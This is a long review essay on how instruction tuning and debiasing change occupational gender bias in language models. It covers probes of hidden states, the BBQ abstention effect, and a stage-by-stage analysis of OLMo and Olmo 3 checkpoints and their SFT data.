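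A language model computes a list of numbers, usually several thousand, for every token at each layer. This list is called the hidden state, and later layers use it to predict the next word. A probe is a simple tool for trying to read a property, here gender, from the hidden state.

One common probe measures where a text falls along a gender direction in the model's hidden states. To find this direction, the researcher runs pairs such as "woman" and "man" through the model, subtracts the second hidden state from the first, and combines the differences into a vector *v* of length 1. The score of any other text with hidden state *h* is the dot product *h*·*v*, and a positive score means the text falls on the female side. If "My friend is a nurse" scores high and "My friend is an electrician" scores low, the model encodes a gender difference between the jobs, although neither sentence mentions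 gender.

Much of the information about a name's gender that a classifier can read from a model's hidden state lies along a single direction. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, trained classifiers to predict whether a first name was mostly female or mostly male. For Llama 3.1 8B, one type of classifier was right for 75.5% of names using the whole hidden state, 75.2% using only the score along the gender direction, and 47.1% using a random direction. For Mistral 7B, the gender direction was less accurate, at 67.8% against 74.0% for the whole hidden state.

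A classifier may partly memorise its training examples, so its accuracy can be misleading. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) therefore uses a stricter probe, which is trained on growing portions of the data to measure how easily it can extract gender.

### Debiasing a model, then probing it

Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, measured expressed and encoded bias with the same neutral prompts. Earlier studies had often found only a weak relationship between the two, but they had used different prompts and datasets for each. Here every prompt gives a profession to someone of unstated gender, as in "My friend is a nurse". There were 14 professions and six ways of referring to the person, and the model continued each prompt ten times, which made 60 continuations per profession.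 A larger language model labelled each continuation female, male or neutral. With *F*, *M* and *N* as the three counts, the expressed bias of a profession is

(*F* − *M*) / (*F* + *M* + *N*)

which runs from −1 if every continuation is male to 1 if every one is female. The polarisation of the whole set is the average distance of the professions' scores from their mean *m*, divided by 1 + |*m*|.

To measure encoded bias, the researchers scored the hidden state at the end of each prompt along a gender direction. They then compared the spread of these scores across professions with the spread along 200 random directions. Prompts about diseases, months, languages and colours served as controls.

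Bouchouchi and colleagues then fine-tuned three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, on more than 12,000 examples adapted from datasets such as WinoBias and BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. This was deliberate debiasing, so it is weak evidence about what ordinary instruction data does. The models they call "base" were also the released instruction-tuned versions, so any change the original tuning made to the associations from pre-training happened before the experiment began.

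Debiasing greatly reduced the expressed bias. In Llama, for example, the score for electricians went from −0.90 to −0.17. The encoded spread also narrowed, but it stayed above the range for random directions. The ordering of professions inside the model largely survived, since the encoded scores after debiasing predicted the originally expressed biases about as well as the original encoded scores did.

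Two more realistic tasks gave different results. In short reading texts for people learning English, debiasing cut Llama's polarisation from 0.28 to 0.08. In bedtime stories, it did not reduce polarisation. This may be the study's best evidence of masking, since the story prompts didn't ask for stereotypes. A prompt that did ask for traditional gender roles also restored strong polarisation, though a model could comply merely because it has learned what the stereotypes are.

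### What "unknown" does to a bias score

The electricians' score of −0.17 could come from 35 male and 25 female continuations out of 60, or from 10 male, 50 neutral and no female ones. In the second case, every electrician with a stated gender is still a man. Bouchouchi and colleagues report that continuations became more neutral overall, so at least part of the improvement came from leaving gender out.

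*Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2026) studied this kind of abstention in 30 models, including 12 pairs of base and tuned versions from the Llama and Gemma families. One of its tests was BBQ, whose gender questions cover other stereotypes as well as those about jobs. In BBQ's ambiguous questions, the text doesn't reveal which of two people the question is about, so the correct answer is "unknown".

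The bias score for these questions is the lean among definite answers multiplied by the share of questions that the model got wrong by giving a definite answer. The lean is twice the stereotypical share of definite answers, minus 1. The following made-up example has 100 questions and uses the paper's convention of multiplying both figures by 100.

| | Stereotypical | Against the stereotype | Unknown | Lean | Bias score |
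|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 60 | 20 | 20 | 50 | 40 |
| After tuning | 15 | 5 | 80 | 50 | 10 |

The bias score falls by three quarters after tuning, but among answers that choose a person, stereotypical ones outnumber the others by three to one both before and after. The tuned model is still better to use, because it gives the right answer, "unknown", four times as often.

Some real pairs come close to this. For Llama 3.2 3B, tuning lowered the gender score from 25.3 to 19.9, while the lean barely changed, from 36.3 to 33.6. In Gemma 2 9B, tuning replaced a definite answer with "unknown" on 73.1% of the ambiguous gender questions, compared with only 11.2% in Llama 2 7B. The answers replaced in Gemma included 1,120 that matched the stereotype and 954 that went against it, so tuning mostly reduced definite answers of both kinds.

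Jeong and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly enforces abstention. Their scores suggest that it often does more, because the gender lean moved closer to zero in eight of the 12 pairs of base and tuned models. In Llama 3.1 8B it fell from 45.2 to 8.5, which abstention alone can't explain. The size of that fall is uncertain, though, because the paper's counts of individual answers imply that the base version's lean on ambiguous questions was only about 9.

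Removing the "unknown" option is another way to detect bias that abstention may hide. On UnQover, a set of questions with two possible answers and no "unknown", stereotyped preferences reappeared in tuned models, especially small ones. GPT-4o mini often abstained on BBQ but favoured women on UnQover. Some tuned models still refused to choose, so this method doesn't always work. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports the refusal rate separately from a stereotype score for the remaining answers. It found that safety-tuned models suppressed bias on tasks that looked like bias tests but left the associations intact on other tasks.

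Jeong and colleagues base their claim that tuning leaves representations alone on centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two models arrange the same set of inputs in their hidden states. In the five pairs of models they summarise, matching layers of the base and tuned versions scored above 0.94 out of a maximum of 1. But CKA compares whole hidden states, and gender may account for a small part of them, so tuning could change a model's links between jobs and genders without much effect on the score. The later layers, which are closest to the output, also changed more than the others.

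### How competent the user seems

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) studied a different link between gender and work. They tested whether a user's gender affects a model's representation of that user's expertise. To get an expertise direction, they subtracted the average hidden state for novices' sentences from the average for experts' sentences, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years". They then asked questions from 20 professions, adding a line such as "For reference, I'm a woman, and I'm a developer", and measured how far the hidden state at the end of the prompt lay along that direction.

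To locate the effect, the researchers changed the hidden states in a middle layer. Pushing the states towards expertise made the answers harder to read, and pushing them towards the novice end made the answers simpler. The same direction also influenced decisions about job applicants. Pushing towards the novice end reduced the share of candidates that Gemma 2 9B recommended hiring from 78.4% to 52.7%, and the share for Llama 3 8B from 95.3% to 41.2%. So the models can use this information, at least when someone changes it directly.

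The evidence for a gender effect is much weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Averaged over professions, the differences between men and women were not significant. In the hiring test, Gemma 2 9B's expertise scores were 67.16 for Black women and 67.01 for Black men, and hiring rates didn't differ significantly by gender in any model. Some professions did show differences, but the direction varied by profession and model. With 20 professions, chance alone would produce about one significant difference per model at the usual 5% threshold.

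Comparing the base and tuned versions suggests that tuning preserves the associations the base model encodes. Tuning generally raised the expertise scores and changed how they were distributed across professions, but left the ordering of demographic groups much the same. The rise is hard to interpret because larger hidden states would also raise the scores, and Fuentes and Mueller didn't divide the scores by the size of the hidden states. In the models' answers, tuning introduced a gap in reading level between users who described themselves as high-income and low-income, but there was no such change for gender. Ordinary tuning can therefore add an expressed bias that wasn't visible in the base model, although the cause could be either new associations or a greater tendency to act on old ones.

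### Does the model use what a probe finds?

A probe can detect information that has no effect on the model's behaviour. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this a main limitation of the method. A hidden state might separate nurses from electricians by gender simply because the training text did, without that difference affecting which word the model predicts next. The "encoded bias" would then be harmless. An and colleagues' results give this objection some support. Across more than 12 million prompts, the internal gender scores of first names had only a limited correlation with biased predictions of people's jobs.

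A model's internal associations can even contradict the ones it expresses. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, showed four models pictures of workers whose gender was impossible to see. When asked to guess, the models called the babysitter a man in 72% to 97% of the pictures, though the internal signal for babysitters often leaned female. That female signal peaked partway through the network and weakened before the output. A probe of the middle layers would therefore have predicted these models' answers poorly.

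The usual test of whether a model uses some information is to remove it and see what changes, an approach that *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced under that name. Bouchouchi and colleagues did this by subtracting from each hidden state its component along the gender direction:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*

In Llama before debiasing, this cut the polarisation of professions from 0.44 to 0.08, about as much as debiasing did. The model was evidently using the information, which answers the simplest form of the objection.

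The ablation result doesn't show that the model was using a separate store of occupational stereotypes. The removed direction came from pairs such as "she" and "he", so removing it may impair the model's ability to express gender at all, whatever the source of its bias. A sound test would also remove a random direction for comparison, as *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) recommends, but this experiment did not. A null result would also have been ambiguous, because behaviour may survive a removal if the model holds the same information elsewhere, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out.

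Activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run into another, could test the origin of a bias more directly. A researcher could give the same sentence about a nurse to a base model and its tuned version, then replace the gender component at one layer of the tuned model with the base model's. If the tuned model's pronouns shifted to the base model's pattern, tuning's change would lie at or before that layer. If they stayed the same, tuning had probably changed how later layers use the information. This requires a gender direction that means the same thing in both models. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) didn't test gender in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, but they found that a direction for truthfulness carried over well from base to tuned models, whereas one for refusing requests did not.

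### Overwriting or masking

The evidence suggests that deliberate debiasing mainly masks bias in a model's output, though it also weakens the underlying associations somewhat. In Llama, the encoded ordering of professions still matched the biases the model had expressed before fine-tuning, which would not be the case if fine-tuning had overwritten the old pattern. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) describes earlier work in which other debiasing methods, meant to stop models relying on misleading correlations, increased the biased information in the models' hidden states.

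In some other cases, tuning seems to do more than mask bias. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 70B on race. Tuning reduced explicit bias, but it made the model more likely to associate "black" with guilt and weapons in indirect tests. The analysis suggests that where "black" and "white" could mean either race or colour, the tuned model treated them as colours, so its safeguards about race didn't apply. Tuning seems to have changed how the model interpreted the words.

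Ordinary instruction tuning might also do the reverse of masking and expose bias that the base model already encodes. *Investigating How LLMs Propagate Female Stereotypes* (Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem, 2026) compared embeddings and outputs in Llama 2 7B and its chat version. The two were significantly correlated in the chat version (0.55), while the base model's pattern was inconsistent. The study covers only seven categories of stereotype, but it fits the OccuGender result that tuning widened the gap between male and female jobs for the same pair of models. A base model may encode a stereotype but express it only erratically because its continuations ramble. Tuning may make the stereotype more visible by teaching the model to answer the question. Expressed bias would then rise even though the tuning data had added no new link between jobs and genders.

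As with the correlations between released models, a preserved ordering doesn't rule out a uniform shift. Bouchouchi and colleagues' measures of encoded bias would miss such a shift, and their polarisation score is designed to largely discount it. To detect it, a study would need to measure both the average encoded score and the spread along a comparable direction in a pre-trained model and in the same model after ordinary instruction tuning.

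## Open models followed through each training stage

Finding out which stage of tuning changes a model's gender associations requires a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from the end of each stage. Most companies don't publish checkpoints, but the Allen Institute for AI does, along with its training data. Two studies used its 7-billion-parameter models to follow occupational gender bias through training. Both found that tuned models write about women much more often than their base models do, and that the manual trades remain the occupations most associated with men.

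### 220 occupations in OLMo 7B

In *How far can bias go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) tested three versions of OLMo 7B, an early model from the Allen Institute for AI: the base model, the SFT version, and an Instruct version that also went through DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of preference pairs. They wrote 23 prompts for each version, of which 13 were neutral and 10 described very good or very bad workers. They used 220 occupations and four sampling settings, and collected 50 answers for each combination, which produced about a million texts per version. For comparison, they sampled up to 100,000 documents per occupation from Dolma, the model's pre-training corpus.

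A text counted as female if it contained words such as "she" or "daughter" and no male equivalents, and as male in the opposite case. Thaler and colleagues discarded texts with both kinds of word or neither. For each occupation, let *p* be the female fraction of the gendered words in the remaining texts. The stereotype score is the average distance between this split and an even one, over *n* occupations:

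*S* = (1/*n*) Σ ½ (|*p* − ½| + |(1 − *p*) − ½|) = (1/*n*) Σ |*p* − ½|

The score is 0 if every occupation is evenly split between genders and 0.5 if every occupation has only one gender, so 0.35 corresponds to an average split of 85 to 15. The score was 0.25 for the Dolma corpus, 0.35 for the base model, 0.21 after SFT and 0.25 after DPO. Judging by these averages, the base model seems to have exaggerated the imbalance in its corpus. SFT then seems to have removed much of that imbalance, and DPO seems to have restored a little.

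### An average that hides a reversal

The score is an average distance from an even split, so it doesn't show which gender is in the majority. Thaler and colleagues also list how far the female share in each sector of the economy differs from Dolma's, which shows the direction. The last two columns below give the share of women, estimated from both sets of figures.

| Sector | Score, base | Score, SFT | Score, DPO | Women, base | Women, DPO |
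|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 7% | 27% |
| Installation and repair | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 10% | 32% |
| Transportation | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 10% | 44% |
| Protective service | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 12% | 50% |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 12% | 70% |
| Life and social science | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 22% | 81% |
| Administrative support | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 38% | 81% |
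| Personal care and service | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 52% | 77% |
| Healthcare support | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 48% | 87% |

Tuning brought transport and police work close to gender balance, but it made care and office work heavily female, where the base model had split them much more evenly. These changes partly cancel out in the average. The score for science barely moved, even though women's share rose from about a fifth to four fifths.

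A sector's score can likewise hide opposite leanings among its jobs. The base model's 22 sector scores average about 0.26, well below the overall 0.35. This would happen if Thaler and colleagues pooled each sector's jobs before measuring the distance from an even split, because nurses and surgeons, for instance, could then offset each other.

Fitting the formula *t* = *a* + *k*·*b* to the shares for all 22 sectors, where *b* and *t* are the log-odds of a woman before and after tuning, gives a uniform shift *a* of about 1.8 and a gradient factor *k* of about 0.8. A sector that was evenly split in the base model would become 86% female. The main effect was a large shift towards women in all sectors, with only a slight narrowing of the differences between them. These are rough estimates from rounded figures, and they include any effect of the prompts.

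The formula doesn't explain everything. Women's share rose from 12% to 70% in engineering, but only from 10% to 32% in repair work. Neither a uniform shift nor a change of gradient can separate two sectors that start so close together, so something specific to the kind of work must also have mattered, although the engineering figure rests on only three job titles. In general, the male professions moved much further than the manual trades. *Generating the Modal Worker* found a similar divide in four commercial models, which over-represented women in professional roles and over-represented men most among workers such as truck drivers and electricians.

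### Sentence openings and requests

Thaler and colleagues gave the base model the start of a sentence, such as "The carpenter works" or "On a typical day, the carpenter". They gave the tuned versions requests, such as "Describe a specific person who is a carpenter." When the base model completes a sentence, it may use "he" to mean any carpenter, whereas a request for a specific person makes the model invent somebody, often with a name. Some of the apparent shift towards women could therefore come from the change of prompt.

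As a check on wording, the study found that the sampling setting and the type of prompt (neutral, positive or negative) together explained less than 3% of the variation in the share of women within each version. But all the prompts for one version had the same general form. Measuring the effect of form would require giving the tuned versions the sentence openings too.

Comparing the SFT and DPO versions avoids the problem, because both received identical prompts. On average, the female share was 8.5 points below Dolma's in the base model, 10.5 points above it after SFT and 27.1 points above it after DPO. DPO raised the female share in all 22 sectors. The direction of this change isn't in doubt, but its size is somewhat uncertain, because engineering after SFT is about 50% female by the stereotype scores but about 40% by the comparison with Dolma.

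A general sharpening of predictions can't explain the rise. Construction workers were mostly men after SFT, so sharper predictions would have increased the share of men. Instead, the share of women went up. This makes the DPO step the cleanest evidence in either study that a stage of tuning can raise the share of women in a model's answers. However, DPO may have changed the style of the answers, for example by favouring portraits of named people, and the new style may have brought in more women.

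### 15 occupations in Olmo 3

Gadhia and colleagues tested four checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B: base, SFT, DPO and RLVR. They prompted each checkpoint for short stories about a fictional worker in one of 15 occupations, who either had or had not been to university. In half of the experiment the prompt also stated the worker's gender, and in the other half it left the gender open. Each half has 9,600 stories, spread over four sampling temperatures. The half with gender left open has 160 stories per occupation at each checkpoint.

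Another language model, Flan-T5-XL, then labelled each worker as male, female or neither. When the prompt stated a gender, the label matched it 90.5% of the time and was the opposite gender 5.5% of the time. Some of those mismatches may have occurred because the model writing the story, particularly the base model, didn't follow the prompt. Counting pronouns would have been worse, because 15.9% of these stories are in the first person and contain no gendered pronouns.

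To estimate the effect of each stage, Gadhia and colleagues dropped the "neither" stories and fitted a logistic regression:

log-odds(female) = *α*₀ + *α*(stage) + *α*(temperature)·*z* + *α*(university) + *α*(job)

*z* is the temperature in standard deviations from its mean. The stage term is zero for the base model. For each later stage, *e* raised to the power of the stage term gives an odds ratio, which is the odds of a female worker at that stage divided by the odds in the base model. The last column of the table shows each odds ratio divided by the one before it.

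| Checkpoint | Odds ratio against base | 95% interval | Odds ratio against previous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 2.31 |
| DPO | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 1.20 |
| RLVR | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 1.13 |

All three intervals lie well above 1, so the tuned checkpoints clearly chose women more often under Gadhia and colleagues' prompts. The paper also describes a steady rise from stage to stage, but the evidence for that is weaker. The interval for DPO contains the estimates for both SFT and RLVR. Overlapping intervals don't prove that the stages are equal, especially when every checkpoint received the same profiles, but the paper reports no direct test of DPO against SFT or of RLVR against DPO. If the estimates are taken at face value, SFT accounts for nearly three quarters of the total shift in log-odds. In OLMo 7B, DPO accounted for a much larger share.

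Occupation had a far stronger effect than any training stage. The odds of a woman were 0.006 times as high for carpenters as for artists, 0.23 times as high for engineers, 7.40 times for nurses and 8.21 times for secretaries. If, for example, the base model made 80% of its artists women, the regression would predict 2% for carpenters, 48% for engineers and 97% for nurses. After all three stages of tuning, the predictions would be 7%, 74% and 99%. The odds ratio for tuning is the same in every occupation, but the percentage rises much more for engineers than for nurses because nurses were already close to 100%.

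### What the regression takes for granted

Gadhia and colleagues conclude that tuning made workers more often female across occupations, while the base model's stereotypes survived. Their regression can't test this, because it has a term for each stage and a term for each job, but none for combinations of the two. It assumes that SFT multiplies the odds by the same factor, estimated at 2.31, for carpenters, engineers and nurses, and that the log-odds gap between any two jobs never changes. In *t* = *a* + *k*·*b* + *e*, this means setting *k* to 1 and every *e* to 0, then estimating *a*.

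The 42 missing interaction terms between job and training stage (15 jobs, three stages after the base model) would be easy to add, and 160 stories per job and checkpoint should be enough to estimate most of them. Carpenters would be a problem, since a checkpoint may produce no stories about female carpenters. The paper plots the female share for each job at each checkpoint, which supports the weaker claim that the most male jobs stayed the most male. The plot doesn't establish that the shift was uniform, and the results for OLMo 7B give good reason to doubt it. In that model, the odds of a woman rose about 17-fold in engineering but only fourfold in repair work, and a single odds ratio would have fallen somewhere between the two.

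The missing terms matter more because of how the jobs were chosen. Gadhia and colleagues started with 84 titles that appear at least 500 times in the SFT data, and picked 15 based partly on a preliminary audit of the base model. The 15 fall into three groups: jobs that mostly men do but the base model treated as female, jobs that mostly men do and the base model treated as male, and jobs that mostly women do and the base model treated as female. The base model therefore already leaned towards women in two of the three groups.

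With such a list, an increase in *k* can look like an increase in *a*. Suppose tuning only doubled the log-odds for every job. A job at 60% female would go to 69%, and one at 40% to 31%. If most jobs in the sample started above 50%, the overall share of women would rise, and a regression without a gradient term would show a shift towards women.

The temperature results make this worry plausible. Lower temperatures sharpen a model's choices without any training, and they also produced more women. The estimated odds ratio is 0.71 for each standard deviation increase in temperature, so going from the highest setting, 1.0, to the lowest, 0.2, multiplies the odds of a woman by about 2.6, slightly more than SFT does.

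Token entropy, another of the paper's measurements, counts against sharpening as the full explanation. It measures how uncertain the model's next-word predictions are, and it rose after every stage when gender was left open. The tuned checkpoints' predictions were therefore less certain overall, though their predictions about gender might still have been more certain. A job-by-job comparison would settle this. Sharpening could not be responsible if the share of women rose even in jobs that the base model treated as mostly male, as it did in OLMo 7B.

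The prompts differ here too. The base model had to continue a prompt that described the planned story and ended with "The carpenter is". The tuned checkpoints received an instruction and could begin the story in any way, perhaps with a woman's name. Both prompts suggest filling in details such as name, gender and ethnicity, so the contrast is smaller than in the OLMo 7B study. The difference in prompts can affect only the step from base to SFT, because the three tuned checkpoints share a prompt, but that is the only step with otherwise strong evidence.

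That step also covers both SFT datasets that Ettinger and colleagues used, one for Think and one for Instruct. Gadhia and colleagues audited only the Instruct set, Dolci-Instruct-SFT. Most of its mentions of the 15 jobs are male, so simple counts don't predict a shift towards women.

### When the prompt states the gender

In the other half of the experiment, the model couldn't choose a gender, so Gadhia and colleagues compared how it wrote about men and women. Semantic diversity measures how much the content varies among ten stories from the same prompt. Sentiment is the balance of positive and negative sentences. Regard measures how favourably a text presents a person socially, which can differ from its tone, since a cheerful story may still give its hero a lowly role. The table gives the results in standard deviations of each measure, with the gaps after tuning calculated from the paper's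 coefficients.

| | Change for men, base to RLVR | Change for women, base to RLVR | Women minus men, base | Women minus men, RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic diversity | +0.84 | +0.13 | +0.23 | −0.49 |
| Sentiment | −1.63 | −1.23 | +0.04 | +0.44 |
| Regard | −1.57 | −1.40 | +0.20 | +0.37 |

In the base model, stories about women were slightly more varied than stories about men. Tuning made the men's stories much more varied, so they overtook the women's, which changed little and significantly only after SFT. Stories about both genders became less positive, perhaps because the tuned checkpoints were better at following the instruction to include the person's challenges. The drop was smaller for women, though for regard this difference was significant only after DPO.

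These differences are in one respect better evidence of an effect of tuning than the odds ratios are. The base and tuned prompts differ in the same way for men and women, so subtracting one gender's change from the other's should largely cancel the effect of the wording, unless the wording affects stories about men and women differently.

The regression estimates one gender difference for all 15 occupations together, so it can't show whether gender bias depends on the job, such as whether female carpenters fare differently from female nurses. Occupation also had much larger effects than gender. Regard for teachers was 2.15 standard deviations higher than for mechanics, about ten times the gender gap in the base model.

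Most of the pattern disappeared when the model chose the gender itself. Tuning then raised diversity at least as much in stories about women as in stories about men, and sentiment fell more for women than for men, rather than less. In a joint test, the two halves of the experiment differed significantly in diversity and sentiment, but not in regard. The explicit mention of gender therefore seems to matter. Nobody has checked the stories for the reason, but a tuned model told to write about a female mechanic might, for example, keep returning to a plot about a woman proving herself in a man's trade, which would make the stories more alike.

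### Two base models that lean in opposite directions

Tuning shifted the models in the same direction in both studies, but the base models started on opposite sides of the workforce figures. The OLMo 7B base model wrote about a smaller share of women than the workforce contains. Its corpus, Dolma, leans the same way, since only 28 of the 220 occupations appear more often with female words, and the base model's shares of women were lower still. The Olmo 3 base model produced a larger share of women than the BLS figures in nearly all of the 84 occupations on the longer list, so the selection of the final 15 doesn't explain the difference.

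The prompts might explain the difference. "The engineer works" can lead a model to use a generic "he", while the Olmo 3 prompt introduces a personal story and mentions gender and ethnicity as details to fill in. The counting methods also differ. Thaler and colleagues threw out any text with both male and female words, which would remove many stories about a woman with a husband or a man with a daughter. Gadhia and colleagues could keep such stories because they used a classifier to identify the worker's gender.

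A result from *More Women, Same Stereotypes* suggests that the prompts aren't the whole explanation. GPT-2 XL, a base model from 2019, wrote stories in which 82% of the protagonists were men. The prompt asked for the main character's full name, so a generic "he" can't account for this. GPT-4o wrote mostly about women, and the paper suggests that tuning made the difference. But the two models also differ in size, age and pre-training data, so the comparison fits equally well with newer base models favouring women more than older ones do.

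Newer base models could have acquired their tendency to favour women from chatbot-style text. The midtraining of the Olmo 3 base model included instruction data, and recent web crawls probably contain many stories that chatbots wrote. If such text made the base model favour women, Olmo 3 had already undergone part of OLMo 7B's shift before tuning, and comparing its base and tuned checkpoints would understate the influence of tuning-style data. The odds of a woman in the average sector rose about sevenfold in OLMo 7B and roughly threefold in Olmo 3, which is consistent with this explanation. The tests differ too much for this to be more than a hint, but giving both base models both sets of prompts would take little compute and would show how much of the disagreement comes from the wording.

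### Scores that hardly move

A study of a third model, OLMo 2, found almost no change. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) followed the model from its first training steps to its final version, using pairs of sentences, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. The bias score is the fraction of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after adjusting for length. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the score on 320 gender pairs was 0.622 at the last midtraining checkpoint, 0.647 after SFT, 0.659 after DPO and 0.656 in the final version.

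The total rise is 11 pairs out of 320. The score varied between about 0.61 and 0.65 during midtraining alone, so a rise of this size may be noise. The test also isn't very sensitive, because the model scored 0.569 before any training and all of pre-training raised this by only about 8 percentage points. The pairs also cover many gender stereotypes unrelated to work.

This design tests every checkpoint on the same sentences, which rules out differences in prompts. But the score can stay stable even when a model shifts a lot towards women. In many of the gender pairs, one sentence is about a woman and the other about a man. A model that became more likely to write about women would give a higher probability to the sentence about a woman in each of these pairs, which would raise its score on stereotypes about women and lower it on stereotypes about men. OLMo 2 might therefore have moved towards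 women as much as OLMo 7B did without much effect on its score.

Yahia and colleagues also copied hidden states between base and tuned models, including OLMo 2. They first added noise to the word for the person or group in a sentence, which weakened the model's preference for the stereotype. They then restored the original hidden state at one position and layer and measured how much of the preference returned. A hidden state from the base model restored the preference in the tuned model about as well as the tuned model's own, and vice versa. The two models' encodings of these stereotypes therefore remained largely interchangeable after tuning. Like the sentence scores, this result concerns preferences for stereotypes, and it doesn't rule out a general shift towards women.

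*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports similar stability within Olmo 3 7B Instruct, where the neurons most closely linked to social bias were in much the same layers at all eight checkpoints examined. The paper's conclusion that post-training has little or no effect on how neurons encode bias goes further than its evidence. The step numbers it mentions run from 100 to 400, so the checkpoints probably all come from one late stage of tuning. If so, the analysis omits the base model and SFT, the stage where Gadhia and colleagues found the largest change.

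### One base model, two sequences of tuning

Following a model through its training stages shows when a behaviour changes, but each stage combines a training method with a dataset, and either could cause the change. Olmo 3 offers a way to separate the two because the institute tuned the same base model twice, once to produce the Instruct version and once to produce Think, the reasoning version. Both versions went through SFT, DPO and RLVR, but on different data.

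*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) used this to study another behaviour, a bias towards harmless options, in the 32-billion-parameter models. In the Instruct sequence, the bias stayed flat through SFT and jumped at DPO. In the Think sequence, it stayed near the base model's level throughout. DPO alone can't have caused the jump, since both models went through it. The preference data is a better candidate, since the Instruct pairs rank chat answers while the Think pairs contrast strong and weak reasoning.

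Nobody has published the same comparison for occupational gender bias. Running Gadhia and colleagues' story prompts on the Think checkpoints would show whether the shift towards women depends on the chat data. It would also split the SFT step in two, because the Instruct model's SFT started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint. If that checkpoint already wrote about many more women than the base model, most of the odds ratio of 2.31 would be due to the reasoning data or the change of prompt, not to the chat dataset that Gadhia and colleagues searched for a cause.

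## What instruction datasets contain, and which examples matter

Researchers have checked the SFT data for OLMo 7B and Olmo 3, and found mostly men in both. If SFT makes either model write about more women, the reason is probably not that the data contain many female workers.

### Two audits

Thaler and colleagues counted the gendered words that occur with occupations in the Tulu 2 mixture, the SFT data for OLMo 7B. Of these words, 61% were male and 39% female. Computing and maths had the largest male share, at 72%. In installation and repair, a male-dominated field, a surprising 52% of the gendered words were female. This was a brief check in a study of pre-training data, and they give figures for only these two sectors.

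Gadhia and colleagues audited Dolci-Instruct-SFT, which has about 2.1 million examples. They first counted gendered words, such as pronouns, family terms and titles, and found 2,412,130 female and 2,239,724 male ones, a female surplus of 7.7%. The surplus could come from ambiguous words on the lists. The female list includes "miss", which is also a verb, and "ms", which usually means milliseconds in code and science. One false match per twelve or so examples would produce the whole surplus, although the male list also has ambiguous words, such as "pop".

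They then searched the data for 284 occupations and used a classifier to label each worker as male, female or neither. All 284 appear, and for most of them, the gendered mentions are mainly male. This is also true of most of the 15 jobs in their story experiment. The main exceptions are care and secretarial jobs.

No other published audit of an instruction dataset appears to break gender down by occupation. The closest for model-written text is *It is Time to Develop an Auditing Framework* (2024), which reports a check of ChatGPT's short stories, poems and limericks about workers in the most common occupations. The characters' genders followed the imbalance in the real workforce, and the paper warns that models trained on such text would inherit the pattern. But the check covered only a possible source of tuning data, and nobody has shown how much of the pattern reaches an actual dataset.

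### How mostly male data can produce more women

Mostly male data can push a model towards women if the model's own output is even more male. Suppose that at some point in an answer the model gives a female word the probability *p*, and that a fraction *d* of the training examples have a female word there. The average loss at that point is

−*d* ln *p* − (1 − *d*) ln(1 − *p*)

The slope of this loss with respect to the log-odds of a female word is *p* − *d*. Training moves down the slope, so it raises the log-odds when *d* is larger than *p* and lowers them when *d* is smaller. Data that are 39% female would raise the probability of a female word in a model that starts at 25% and lower it in a model that starts at 60%.

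This could account for part of the change in OLMo 7B. In the average sector, about a quarter of the base model's workers were women, so the Tulu 2 mixture had a higher share of women than the model's own writing. Thaler and colleagues suggest that the more balanced data "may explain" the increase. But the two sectors with published figures don't fit this explanation well. The table shows the share of women in each. The figures for Dolma and the models were calculated from the stereotype scores.

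| Sector | Dolma | Base model | Tulu 2 mixture | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and maths | 18% | 13% | 28% | about 50% |
| Installation and repair | 23% | 10% | 52% | 23% |

It seems unlikely that the model simply copied the gender of each job from the Tulu 2 mixture. If it had learned each sector's balance from the SFT data, women's share should have risen most in repair work, where the data were 42 points more female than the base model, and only modestly in computing, to 28% at most. The opposite happened, though this evidence covers only two sectors, and the prompts for the two versions differed.

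In Olmo 3, the odds of a female worker more than doubled at the SFT step, which is harder to explain. Its base model already leaned towards women, so mostly male data should have pulled it towards men. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither the surplus of female words nor the labels for occupations can account for the increase.

Their argument that the 7.7% surplus is too small needs some care, because the surplus describes the make-up of the data, while the odds ratio describes a change in the output. A large change doesn't require lopsided data. If a model made 30% of its workers female, moving to an even split would more than double the odds of a worker being female, and perfectly balanced data could teach it that split. The size of the surplus alone therefore tells us very little about whether the data caused the change. This doesn't make the data a better explanation for Olmo 3,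 though, because its base model leaned towards women in most of the 15 jobs.

### The labels came from the questions

A more serious problem with the occupation labels is that Gadhia and colleagues gave their classifier only the user's side of each conversation, whereas SFT normally trains only on the assistant's answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual practice of setting the loss to zero for every token outside the assistant's answer. The model should learn to respond, and training it to predict the user's question would waste effort and might make it memorise prompts.

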